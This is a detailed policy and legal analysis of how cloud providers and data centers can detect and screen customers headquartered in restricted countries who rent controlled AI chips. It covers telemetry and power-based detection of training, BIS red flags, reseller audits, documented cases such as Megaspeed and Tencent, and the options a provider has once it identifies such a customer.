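A provider may be able to recognize the physical traces of training a model without reading any code or data. The chips in a large training run calculate for a moment and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Training also takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on the same amount of text, because the chips must work out how to adjust each parameter as well as produce an answer.

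According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), it was still unclear whether cloud providers could reliably classify workloads from the data they already collected, particularly if customers tried to disguise them. Heim and colleagues reported that earlier classifiers had distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, but warned that a 5 percent error rate might be too high if providers had to report the results to a regulator.

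Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, conducted a much tougher test. They ran training, inference (using a finished model) and non-AI work on nine types of Nvidia chip. Every second, they recorded nine readings that the chips routinely provide, including temperature, power and memory use. The 1,404 runs totaled about 117 chip-hours. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from these readings whether a chip was training a model.

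The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, detecting 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of other work. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then designed disguised training runs and improved the classifier in response. The hardest disguises exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked. When it had not seen that type of disguise before, it detected between 43 and 87 percent of the training. But it detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised runs that used several chips together.

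The result for several chips is encouraging for chip controls, since a customer near the threshold in section 744.24 has hundreds of H100s. But the largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, so a provider would need to test the method on its own clusters. The main results came from 30-second periods, and a week contains 20,160 of them. If the errors were spread evenly, a chip that never trained anything would set off about 617 false alarms a week, so the provider would also have to combine many readings before acting.

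The method also requires trustworthy readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system or hardware. This fits cloud platform customers fairly well. But a customer that rents whole servers usually controls the operating system too, so the operator cannot rely on reports from software on those servers and may have to measure the machines from outside.

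One outside measurement is a building's total power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for the once-a-second rhythm of training in that power use. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. When simulated operators tried to hide training, the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs over a day, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. Small-scale training experiments suggested that the most effective way of hiding training would require 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

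These figures probably overstate how well a landlord with many tenants could do. In the simulation, one main job took 90 percent of the power available for AI work, whereas Kranji's client might use only a small fraction of a large site's power. Measuring the power used by the tenant's own racks would work better. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center to test against.

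A provider could also ask the customer to declare what it will run and then check the declaration. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a chip while it was idle, training or running models. The monitor compares later measurements with a recording of the declared work, so it needs no examples of forbidden work, but it depends heavily on that recording. If the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised false alarms during 99.97 percent of declared idle time, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. If the operator was already training a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm about the declared work.

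None of these methods reveals where a developer's parent company is headquartered, which is what the chip controls depend on. A developer in Shanghai and a developer in Amsterdam who train the same model with the same software will produce the same power use and chip readings.

Even a very accurate classifier would therefore do little to narrow the search. A provider might have 400 large customers, half of which train models, with 10 of those 200 passing computing power to a D:5 company without saying so. At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, and treating each customer as a single test, the provider would flag about 198 of the customers that train models and 6 of the others. About 10 of these 204 customers would have a hidden D:5 user, and the other 194 or so would have done nothing wrong. The share with a hidden D:5 user would be about 5 percent among flagged customers, compared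 with 2.5 percent among all 400.

The classifier is more useful for catching false statements. If Kranji says that its client renders films, but the readings show hundreds of chips training a model for six weeks, the provider has a specific reason to demand the client's name. The provider does not need to prove training to apply the threshold, because BIS wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models. A training alert also cannot settle whether the exemption for commercial recommender systems applies, since those systems need training too.

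### The warning signs BIS published in May 2025

Technical data will rarely identify the user, so a provider has to rely largely on asking questions and judging whether the answers make sense. The most specific official help is *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which BIS issued on May 13, 2025, mainly for companies that sell chips and servers. It lists eleven red flags, grouped by subject below.

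| Subject | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Purchase history | The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022. Or it did, but received significantly more afterward. |
| Address and online presence | The customer gives only a home address for more chips than one person would use. It has little or no online presence, or its website differs suspiciously between languages. The end user's address is really a law office, virtual office or shipping company. The customer's address matches or resembles that of a restricted party. |
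| Destination and parent | The seller does not know where the chips will end up, or cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The buyer's address is in a country for which the chips need a license. |
| Other parties | The named recipient, such as a bank or freight forwarder, would not normally need many AI chips. |
| Data center | The data center does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips. |
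| Users of rented chips | A company that rents out computing power does not or cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. |

The red flags vary a lot in how informative they are. Having received no advanced chips before October 2022 means little by itself, because that is true of any AI cloud company founded in the past four years. An undisclosed parent company is much more informative. For rentals, the last red flag matters most, because it makes a provider's ignorance of its users a warning sign for its chip supplier. That flag mentions only China, whereas section 744.24 covers all D:5 countries and Macau.

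BIS also recommends seven checks on new customers and on companies that rent out chips, especially outside a group of mostly US-allied countries. The supplier should check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its business fits the order. Before doing business, the supplier should tell the customer that the chips are subject to the EAR and obtain a signed certification naming the end user, the intended use and the other parties. It should also get the data center to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS calls it a best practice for the supplier to visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm those statements.

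The seventh check is whether the data center can power more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced AI chips, which calls for extra scrutiny. That figure is too high to be a guide to the November rule. Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, so the 758 chips at the threshold in section 744.24 need only about one megawatt before cooling. Newer chips reach the threshold with less power. A provider that reserved its careful checks for 10-megawatt sites would overlook many rentals that reach the threshold.

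The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote this guidance before the November 2026 rule made the headquarters of a data center's users important in its own right. In its summary of that rule, BIS requires due diligence but does not set out the steps. The rule also amends part 732 of the EAR, which contains BIS's general guidance on red flags, so companies need to read the current version alongside the 2025 list.

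Lawyers were applying the list to rentals before the rule came out. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), published on October 30, advised developers of US data centers to use BIS's red flags when checking tenants and cloud customers. Companies also may not "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning the facts. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips. A data center would be doing much the same if it told Kranji it would rather not know who Kranji's clients are.

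### Making resellers identify their clients

A data center that cannot see Kranji's clients can require Kranji, by contract, to identify them. BIS recommends that chip suppliers get a written promise from each customer to follow the EAR and to "flow-down" the same requirements to its own customers. If the customer rents out chips, BIS also suggests that the customer state that it is not providing them to train AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The chip supplier would put these terms in its contract with the data center, which would put them in its contract with Kranji.

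A useful contract would require a reseller to establish each client's headquarters, ultimate parent and end users before giving access, and to report any changes. It would bar clients from reselling the chips without the data center's consent, and it would let the data center suspend access if the reseller did not answer its questions. These terms matter partly because it is unclear whether a reseller that never holds the chips needs its own license, and a contract gives the data center a claim against the reseller even if the Bureau of Industry and Security has none.

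The data center cannot tell from Kranji's signature whether Kranji does the checks, so it also needs audit rights. An auditor could first compare the chip-hours the data center measured with those that Kranji billed to named clients. In a 30-day month, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose the data center's records show that the chips were busy for 650,000 of them, but Kranji's invoices to a film studio and a bank account for only 74,000:

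650,000 − 74,000 = 576,000 unexplained chip-hours

576,000 ÷ 720 hours = 800 chips in constant use

Kranji may have used the 800 chips itself, or it may have a client it has not mentioned. The auditor has to find out which by checking Kranji's contracts, its incoming payments and the accounts it created. The right to inspect these records therefore has to cover Kranji's dealings with its clients as well as with the data center. If a client also resells, the auditor will need the same right to inspect that client's dealings with its own customers.

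Avellar and Grunewald propose something similar for cloud providers. Each provider would use its allocation logs, bills and usage records to calculate how many operations each customer had performed, and would report the totals to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as moderately effective. Section 744.24 limits the computing power available to D:5 companies, not the number of operations they perform over time, so the reports would have to show how many chips each customer had at once. A six-month total could hide a week in which a customer had 1,000 chips.

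They also want providers to share information, since a customer can divide its work among several of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the same weakness in billing records, which cover only one provider's customers. Banks in the United States already share some information about suspected financial crime, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies could do the same. Sharing would help with resellers only if the records named the final users. Otherwise, two data center operators would learn only that they both rent to Kranji.

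Visits to the data center are less useful for rentals than for smuggling. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas to stand in for servers that had already left. An inspector who tests the machines properly can catch that. In Kranji's case, all 1,000 chips are real, working and where they should be. An inspection would confirm this, as would technology that verifies a chip's location, but neither would reveal the developer in Shenzhen.

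Auditors would also need some independence from the companies that pay them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit auditors to confirm that companies did their customer checks, but no such system exists yet. They acknowledge that a company could avoid scrutiny by not reporting the customers it should. BIS could catch some omissions by comparing the reports with export and shipping records. Those records would include the Malaysian data center, which received chips, but not Kranji, which received none.

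Some chip sellers have told specialist chip-rental firms that they will not supply chips if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. This goes further than section 744.24, which allows rentals below the threshold. Sellers may prefer a complete ban because they have no good way to monitor how much computing power a data center's Chinese customers use each day. The data center still has to find out who is behind its resellers, and the resellers now have a stronger reason not to name a Chinese client, since the data center could lose its chip supply over even a small one.

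## Documented cases of Chinese companies renting controlled chips

In most of the well-documented rentals, the company supplying the chips knew who its Chinese customer was. ByteDance, Tencent and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly rented under their own names, while Alibaba used a Singapore subsidiary that can be traced to it through corporate records. Several Chinese universities sought access through resellers. Other cases concern chips that may have been smuggled into China, and a list of the customers renting them would not show how they got there.

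Most of the evidence comes from newspapers citing unnamed people or internal documents. US officials have made detailed public statements about only one of the providers, Megaspeed, and have announced no charges against it.

| User | Owner of the chips | Location | Customer of record | Number of chips | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | ByteDance | About 36,000 planned | Rental lawful, according to Nvidia |
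| Tencent | Oracle, apparently | Southeast Asia | Tencent | About 100,000, model undisclosed | Rental lawful |
| INF Tech | Indosat | Indonesia | INF Tech | About 2,300 | Rental apparently lawful, sale open to argument |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed group | Southeast Asia | Apex, a Singapore subsidiary | Part of a stock of up to 136,000 | Rental apparently lawful, possible export violations under investigation |
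| Chinese universities | Amazon in some cases, otherwise unnamed | Unclear | Chinese resellers | Probably very few at Amazon, 4,000 in one tender with no named provider | Apparently lawful |
| Unknown | Two Shanghai companies, apparently | Shanghai | No rental known | At least one rack of 72, plus one server | Shipment unlawful without a license |

### Tenants who used their own names

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware, the cloud company Aolani would own and operate the 500-rack cluster, worth around $2.5 billion. Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, would supply the hardware. ByteDance was also considering a site in Indonesia with more than 7,000 B200s.

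Aolani told the Journal that it had roughly $100 million worth of hardware, so the new cluster would cost about 25 times as much as its existing hardware. An order that large from a company that small should make a supplier ask who is behind it, though in this case ByteDance's role was not secret. Nvidia said ByteDance could lawfully use the cluster if it was built in compliance with US export controls, and Aolani told Reuters that it follows those controls, according to the news site Particle.news.

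Better identification would not have changed whether the rental was lawful, but it might have affected the sale of the servers to Aolani. Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was paying for Aolani's expansion. If ByteDance had paid for the servers in advance, an official could argue that Aolani was buying them "for" a company headquartered in Beijing, and that the seller therefore needed a license. To learn whether ByteDance had paid, a supplier would have to ask about loans and customer deposits, which an ordinary identity check does not cover.

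The US government had worried about such arrangements for at least two years. In 2024, according to The Decoder, it made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, to keep its access to Nvidia chips. That condition applied only to G42. The planned Malaysian cluster would be more than a hundred times the section 744.24 threshold.

Tencent's deal with the American cloud company Oracle is larger still. The Financial Times reported it in early October 2026, six weeks before BIS announced the new rule. According to Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, Tencent is renting the chips in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers for five years, or 43,800 hours:

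$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 43,800 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip per hour

Downing estimates this is 43 percent below the standard price for an H100. Tencent may have received a discount for signing such a large contract and paying an estimated 30 percent upfront, a figure given in *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). The chips may also be older or weaker than H100s, and neither company has named the model.

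The chip model matters more to this deal than any further fact about the customer. If the chips are H100s, 100,000 of them come to about 132 times the threshold, and Oracle needs a license by February 17, 2027 to keep serving Tencent. H20s do not count toward the threshold.

Oracle had little left to learn about Tencent, a publicly traded company headquartered in Shenzhen. The US Defense Department added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, which Tencent called a mistake. The listing mainly restricts what the department itself may buy, and it did not stop Oracle from renting chips to Tencent.

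The Information reported in 2024 that Oracle was already renting Nvidia's best chips to ByteDance for use inside the United States. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, had sought a similar deal with other cloud providers. The providers again knew who they were dealing with, and section 744.24 still does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

INF Tech rented far fewer chips than ByteDance or Tencent. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 2,304 chips in all, from Nvidia to Aivres and then to the Indonesian phone company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which paid about $100 million for them. Before that sale, according to the Journal, Aivres had helped arrange for INF Tech to rent the chips. This timing raises a harder legal question than the ByteDance and Tencent deals do. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied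 with US export controls.

Aivres and Indosat therefore knew who would use the chips. The usual checks would have told them more about the customer but given them no reason to stop. INF Tech's founder is a US citizen, so a provider that looked only at his passport would have missed the company's Shanghai headquarters. Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, owns part of Aivres, but the suspended affiliates rule covers only foreign companies, and Aivres is American.

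The date of INF Tech's contract would have been the most useful fact, because the government has a stronger case that the chips were "for" INF Tech if the company agreed to rent them before they were sold. A provider that records its tenants' names but not when they first negotiated would lack this evidence.

### Alibaba and Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, is the provider US officials have investigated most publicly. Thairath Online reports that Bloomberg's analysis of customs records found Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, into Malaysia and Indonesia since 2023. More than half were Blackwell chips. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) cites another Bloomberg report that Megaspeed rented much of its computing power to Alibaba.

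The customer of record was Apex Enterprise Solutions, whose name doesn't mention Alibaba but whose ownership is easy to trace. Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, reports from corporate records that Apex's immediate parent is the Cayman Islands company Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding. Apex's registered address is in a Singapore building that Alibaba leases.

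This is the same kind of ownership chain as the one above Seletar, the invented Singapore company, but a provider could trace it much more easily because Alibaba is a listed company that publishes its accounts and the address of its Hangzhou headquarters. A screening program that compared only the name "Apex Enterprise Solutions" with the Entity List would have found nothing before November 2026. Looking up Apex's shareholders would have quickly revealed the link to Alibaba, and Megaspeed, which was receiving very large sums from Apex, very likely knew of it already.

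Apex signed a services agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and was due to prepay up to about $474 million that June, according to documents Bloomberg found. The contract did not state its purpose, but a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg it was for renting AI computing power. Reuters later reviewed internal Megaspeed records that showed $3.6 billion in deposits from the Alibaba unit (Stanciuc, 2026: *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). The records also showed an $804 million order for Nvidia's GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur.

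The $13.3 billion total in those records is a poor measure of how much computing power Alibaba rented. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the total covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions from 2024 and 2025. Around $300 million of the agreements in the records were between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Some of Apex's deposits were refundable, and some of its agreements were for computing power that Megaspeed was to supply as late as 2028.

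Under BIS's published position, Megaspeed could lawfully rent chips outside China to a Chinese company. But the prepayments raise the same question as the ByteDance plan, and the evidence is better. If Apex's money paid for particular servers, and Megaspeed ordered them after promising Apex their use, the government could argue that the servers were for Alibaba from the start. Megaspeed's best answer would be that customers often pay in advance for services and a deposit does not make the customer the buyer of the equipment.

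In June 2024, Liang reports, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix also pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security for its contractual obligations. Such a pledge does not normally give the lender possession. But if Speedmatrix defaulted and Apex took over servers containing advanced AI chips, the transfer would need a license because Apex has a Chinese parent. A provider's customer file would list Apex as a tenant, but the pledge that might let Apex acquire the servers would be recorded in the loan file.

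Megaspeed's ownership also mattered, because its suppliers needed a license if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It reportedly separated from 7Road, a Chinese game company, in 2023. A supplier could have found the old name in the Singapore register and asked who had bought the business. Nvidia told the New York Times in 2025 that Megaspeed had no shareholders in China and that, after its own inquiry, Nvidia had no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

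The legality of the sale to Megaspeed could have depended on the buyer's identity, but not on the tenant's identity alone. The two identity checks use the same registers and kinds of documents, but a mistake about Megaspeed's parent could have meant that every shipment to Megaspeed was illegal.

### What the US government knew about Megaspeed

The Commerce Department opened its investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). It asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

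BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, 2026, 17 months after that visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China.

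The New York Times gave a different account of the delay, relayed in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). The newspaper reported that Commerce halted its investigation in 2025 and passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators. Commerce officials said the senior official in question had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered. The joint statement presents the handover as the next step after the visit.

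On either account, the government already knew who Megaspeed was. Officials had the company's address and answers from its chief executive, and they had asked Nvidia for its sales records. They may have lacked proof of a crime, or they may have had a reason to wait. A provider's customer file would have helped only if they lacked proof, and only if it recorded more than the tenant's identity.

The November listing covers Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four related companies in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex. BIS listed them because of a "significant risk" that they will be involved in diversion, but did not say in the rule that any of them has diverted a chip, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS will presumptively deny applications to supply them with anything subject to the EAR.

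Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to challenge the decision by every legal means. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025.

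A provider that screens Apex today will find it listed. The listing restricts the supply of chips to Apex but does not by itself forbid renting chips to it, as Radar Digital also notes. The more immediate obstacle to a large new rental is Apex's parent in Hangzhou, which a provider could have identified just as easily in 2024.

*Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation which reported that Alibaba co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called the report "groundless". If Megaspeed had known that its chips were serving a prohibited military use, the rental could have needed a license even before November 2026. But Alibaba's role in the laboratory does not show what ran on the chips. Investigators would need evidence about the work itself, such as project contracts or accounts from people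 who did it.

### Universities that bought through resellers

In August 2024, Reuters published the best evidence that Chinese users were reaching American cloud services through other companies. It examined more than 50 public tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese institutions that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services as the provider but went through Chinese intermediaries.

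Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Yunda Technology supplied the account. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that was developing its own language model, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS services because it could not get enough computing power from Alibaba's cloud. The lab told Reuters that it did not go through with the purchase. AWS said it complies with all applicable US laws.

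Asking resellers for their clients' names would have changed little in these cases, even though they are where it would seem to help most. Under the rules in force in 2024, AWS could generally have rented the same chips to Shenzhen University directly. AWS might not have known which university was using an account, but because the reseller was based in China, it would have known that the account belonged to a Chinese company. The headquarters test now depends on that fact.

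These amounts were also small. At $2 per chip per hour, $28,000 pays for 14,000 chip-hours, or fewer than two chips running for a year, and AWS probably charged more than $2. Ten purchases of that size would still have been far below the threshold in section 744.24.

The client's name would have mattered more in the case of an institute at the University of Science and Technology of China, which sought to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. The Commerce Department had added the university to the Entity List in May 2024. A procurement document lists Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management as having fulfilled the tender but does not name the cloud provider. If that provider had known the client's name, it could have read BIS's reasons for the listing and asked why the university wanted the chips.

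Tencent's reported use of chips in Japan also involved an intermediary, on a far larger scale. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips operated by Datasection, a Japanese company, through a third party under a contract worth more than $1.2 billion. Datasection has since begun receiving servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips at another facility, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*, but the announcement does not link them to Tencent.

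This rental is less firmly documented than Tencent's deal with Oracle. If the report is right, the customer of record and the user were different companies, and checking only the contracting party would have missed Tencent. The rental would still have been lawful in 2025. Today, Datasection and its suppliers would have to know that Tencent was the user to work out whether they need a license.

None of these cases closely resembles Kranji, the hypothetical reseller that hides a large Chinese client from the data center's operator. This is only weak evidence that such resellers are rare, because well-hidden rentals are less likely to be discovered. Reuters found the university purchases because Chinese public institutions publish their tenders, which a private developer in Shenzhen doesn't have to do. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a $7 billion contract than about 800 chips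 rented through a small company in Singapore.

### Chips that may have gone to China

Megaspeed also faces suspicion that some of its hardware ended up in China. According to Crypto News Navigator, Bloomberg found a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed had imported and the hardware it had deployed. Such a gap can be innocent, since new servers can spend months in a warehouse while a data center waits for power, and customs records may not show a later lawful sale. A physical count could narrow the possibilities, and Megaspeed's census might settle the matter if the auditors match serial numbers with purchase records and publish the result.

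Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia, ABC News reports. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that the inquiry was continuing and Singapore did not want companies to use it "as a conduit" around US controls. Bridge Data Centres, a data center landlord owned by Bain Capital, had already removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware. Bridge was seeking billions of dollars in financing at the time, so it had its own reasons to avoid a tenant under suspicion.

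If chips did go missing, a complete list of the customers renting Megaspeed's remaining servers would not show it. Alibaba could genuinely be renting servers in Malaysia while someone else shipped other servers to China. But the list could help indirectly. If Megaspeed owned 136,000 chips and its customers' bills accounted for only half of them, an investigator would know to ask about the other 68,000.

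The clearest public evidence of Blackwell chips inside China comes from loan documents. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that two companies installed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. One, Shanghai Shuoyao, offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The other, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan.

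Bloomberg used a serial number in the documents to trace the rack to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Shuoyao said its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The documents do not show who brought the rack into China, and the link to Huang does not prove that Megaspeed was involved.

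Checks on cloud customers would not have helped with this rack. Users in China don't need to rent a chip in Malaysia if they can use one in Shanghai, and a Chinese owner has no reason to screen its own users against American lists. The relevant customer was the rack's first buyer. If Gigabyte or a distributor recorded that buyer and the delivery address, investigators can start there and trace the resales. Kezhan's parent company is in Tokyo, which might reassure a supplier that checked only ownership, but a shipment to Shanghai needs a license regardless of who owns the recipient.

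Prosecutors have concentrated on hardware. They have charged 17 defendants in six investigations in connection with alleged chip smuggling, according to the joint statement of November 17. Also in November, a Chinese national faced charges over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. These numbers do not measure how common smuggling is compared with renting, because prosecutors could seldom charge anyone for renting abroad, which was usually lawful until November 2026.

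Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. Huang, who had briefly lost his job in November over a relationship with Alice Huang, said Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to Newsweek, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or its chief executive. These statements do not establish what happened to Megaspeed's chips, and senators indicated that they would keep investigating.

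## What a provider can do after identifying a restricted customer

Oracle knew it was renting to Tencent, and Aolani planned its Malaysian cluster for ByteDance. A provider that knows who its customer is can turn the customer away, rent it fewer chips, report it to the government or apply for a license. If the rules require a license, only BIS can grant it. Under BIS's general guidance on red flags, a company that still has doubts after asking questions should hold off on the transaction or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a license application.

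The provider's discretion depends on which rule applies to the customer. An American provider must refuse a customer on Treasury's SDN List. A data center in Malaysia needs a license before it takes on D:5 tenants above the threshold in section 744.24. If the tenant stays below the threshold, or the chips are in Virginia, the provider can usually decide for itself whether to serve the customer.

### Refusing a customer or ending its contract

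American law generally lets a business choose its customers, but civil rights law forbids refusing a contract because of someone's race or ancestry. A provider can safely turn away a developer because its headquarters are in Shanghai, but would have a much weaker legal position if it closed accounts because the engineers had Chinese names. A provider with staff or assets in China also faces risk under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory.

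Ending a contract is harder than refusing to sign one. Suppose the Malaysian data center company has rented 2,000 H100s to the Shanghai developer for three years at $2 per chip per hour, or about $35 million a year. If the company stops service after one year without a right to do so, the developer can claim the cost of replacing the chips for the remaining two years.

Many contracts have a clause that lets a provider stop service if continuing would break the law. That clause may not cover tenants who were there before the November rule, because the rule does not plainly forbid serving them, although their data centers could face "future export restrictions." The developer could argue that the provider is ending the contract for a commercial reason, to protect its chip supply. A Malaysian court might also reject an American regulation as an excuse for breaking a Malaysian contract. A better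 clause would let the provider suspend service if BIS refuses a license, if a supplier threatens to stop deliveries, or if the customer will not name its parent company.

Lawyers were recommending such changes before the rule came out. Latham & Watkins advised providers in March 2026 to add contract terms that protect them if the government restricts remote access, and advised the providers' customers to plan for losing that access. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) told data center companies to review existing and future contracts. Disputes can be larger when customers have prepaid. If Tencent paid 30 percent of its $7 billion Oracle contract upfront, as one report estimated, a cutoff could put about $2.1 billion in dispute.

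Ending the rental does not make an illegal chip purchase legal. If the provider learns that its chips reached Malaysia without a required license, the EAR forbid it to keep using, storing or servicing them, whoever the tenant is. It can ask BIS for permission to continue. BIS's guidance of May 2026 gave some data centers temporary relief from this prohibition, but a provider that has just discovered a prepaid contract that predates its chip order should check whether the relief covers it.

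### Renting the customer less

A provider that wants to keep the Shanghai developer without applying for a license could cut it from 2,000 H100s to 750, which have an aggregate TPP of about 11.9 million. The developer would keep enough chips to do useful work, and the provider would have 1,250 to rent to someone else. Until it found another tenant, it would lose revenue:

1,250 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $21.9 million a year

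The contract should state the cap in TPP, not in number of chips. If the provider later replaced the 750 H100s with 750 B300s, the total would rise to 45 million TPP, almost four times the threshold. The provider also has to enforce the cap. A cloud platform can set a quota that blocks new machines once the customer reaches it. A company that hands over whole servers can do this more simply by limiting how many it hands over.

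The law permits a genuine reduction, but the EAR also prohibit acting with intent to evade them, so the provider should not help the developer move the other 1,250 chips to a newly formed affiliate. If the provider knows that both companies belong to the same Shanghai group, the second contract is evidence against the provider. Other D:5 tenants may also use up the allowance if BIS counts them together. Some chip sellers reportedly forbid any rental to Chinese companies, so the provider could lose its supplier even if its cap satisfies section 744.24.

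### Keeping records

Part 762 of the EAR generally requires companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated computing power as outside the EAR, the requirement covered a data center's chip purchases but generally not its rentals. BIS amended part 762 in the November rule, and a provider now needs rental records anyway to show that it stayed under the threshold.

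Besides each D:5 customer's identity, the provider needs to know how many chips of each type the customer had at any one time and when the customer first discussed the contract. It should also record why it accepted a doubtful customer. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects companies to need "transaction-level documentation" as scrutiny of cloud services grows, and Latham & Watkins suggests logging who uses cloud resources.

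A provider's records can count against it. Suppose a salesperson writes that Kranji, the invented Singapore reseller, is "probably fronting for someone in Shenzhen", and nobody follows up. The note would help BIS show that the provider was aware of a high probability that Kranji was a front. Deleting the note later would be worse, because companies may not destroy records that BIS has requested. It is safer to investigate the suspicion and record the findings in the same file.

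Privacy law, however, limits how long the provider can keep some of this material. European law, for example, requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The provider can meet most of its export control needs with company records and chip counts, and has much less reason to keep copies of every engineer's passport.

### Applying for a license

A provider outside the United States can apply to BIS for permission to reexport chips or transfer them within a country. If the chips are still in the United States, the applicant has to be someone there, usually the seller. Either way, the applicant needs the tenant's cooperation, because BIS will want to know who the tenant is, who controls it and what it will do with the chips.

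BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case and can grant a license with conditions. It might limit the Shanghai developer to 1,500 chips, ban subletting or require monthly usage reports. A provider can write the same limits into its contract, but an unlicensed rental above the threshold would still be unlawful.

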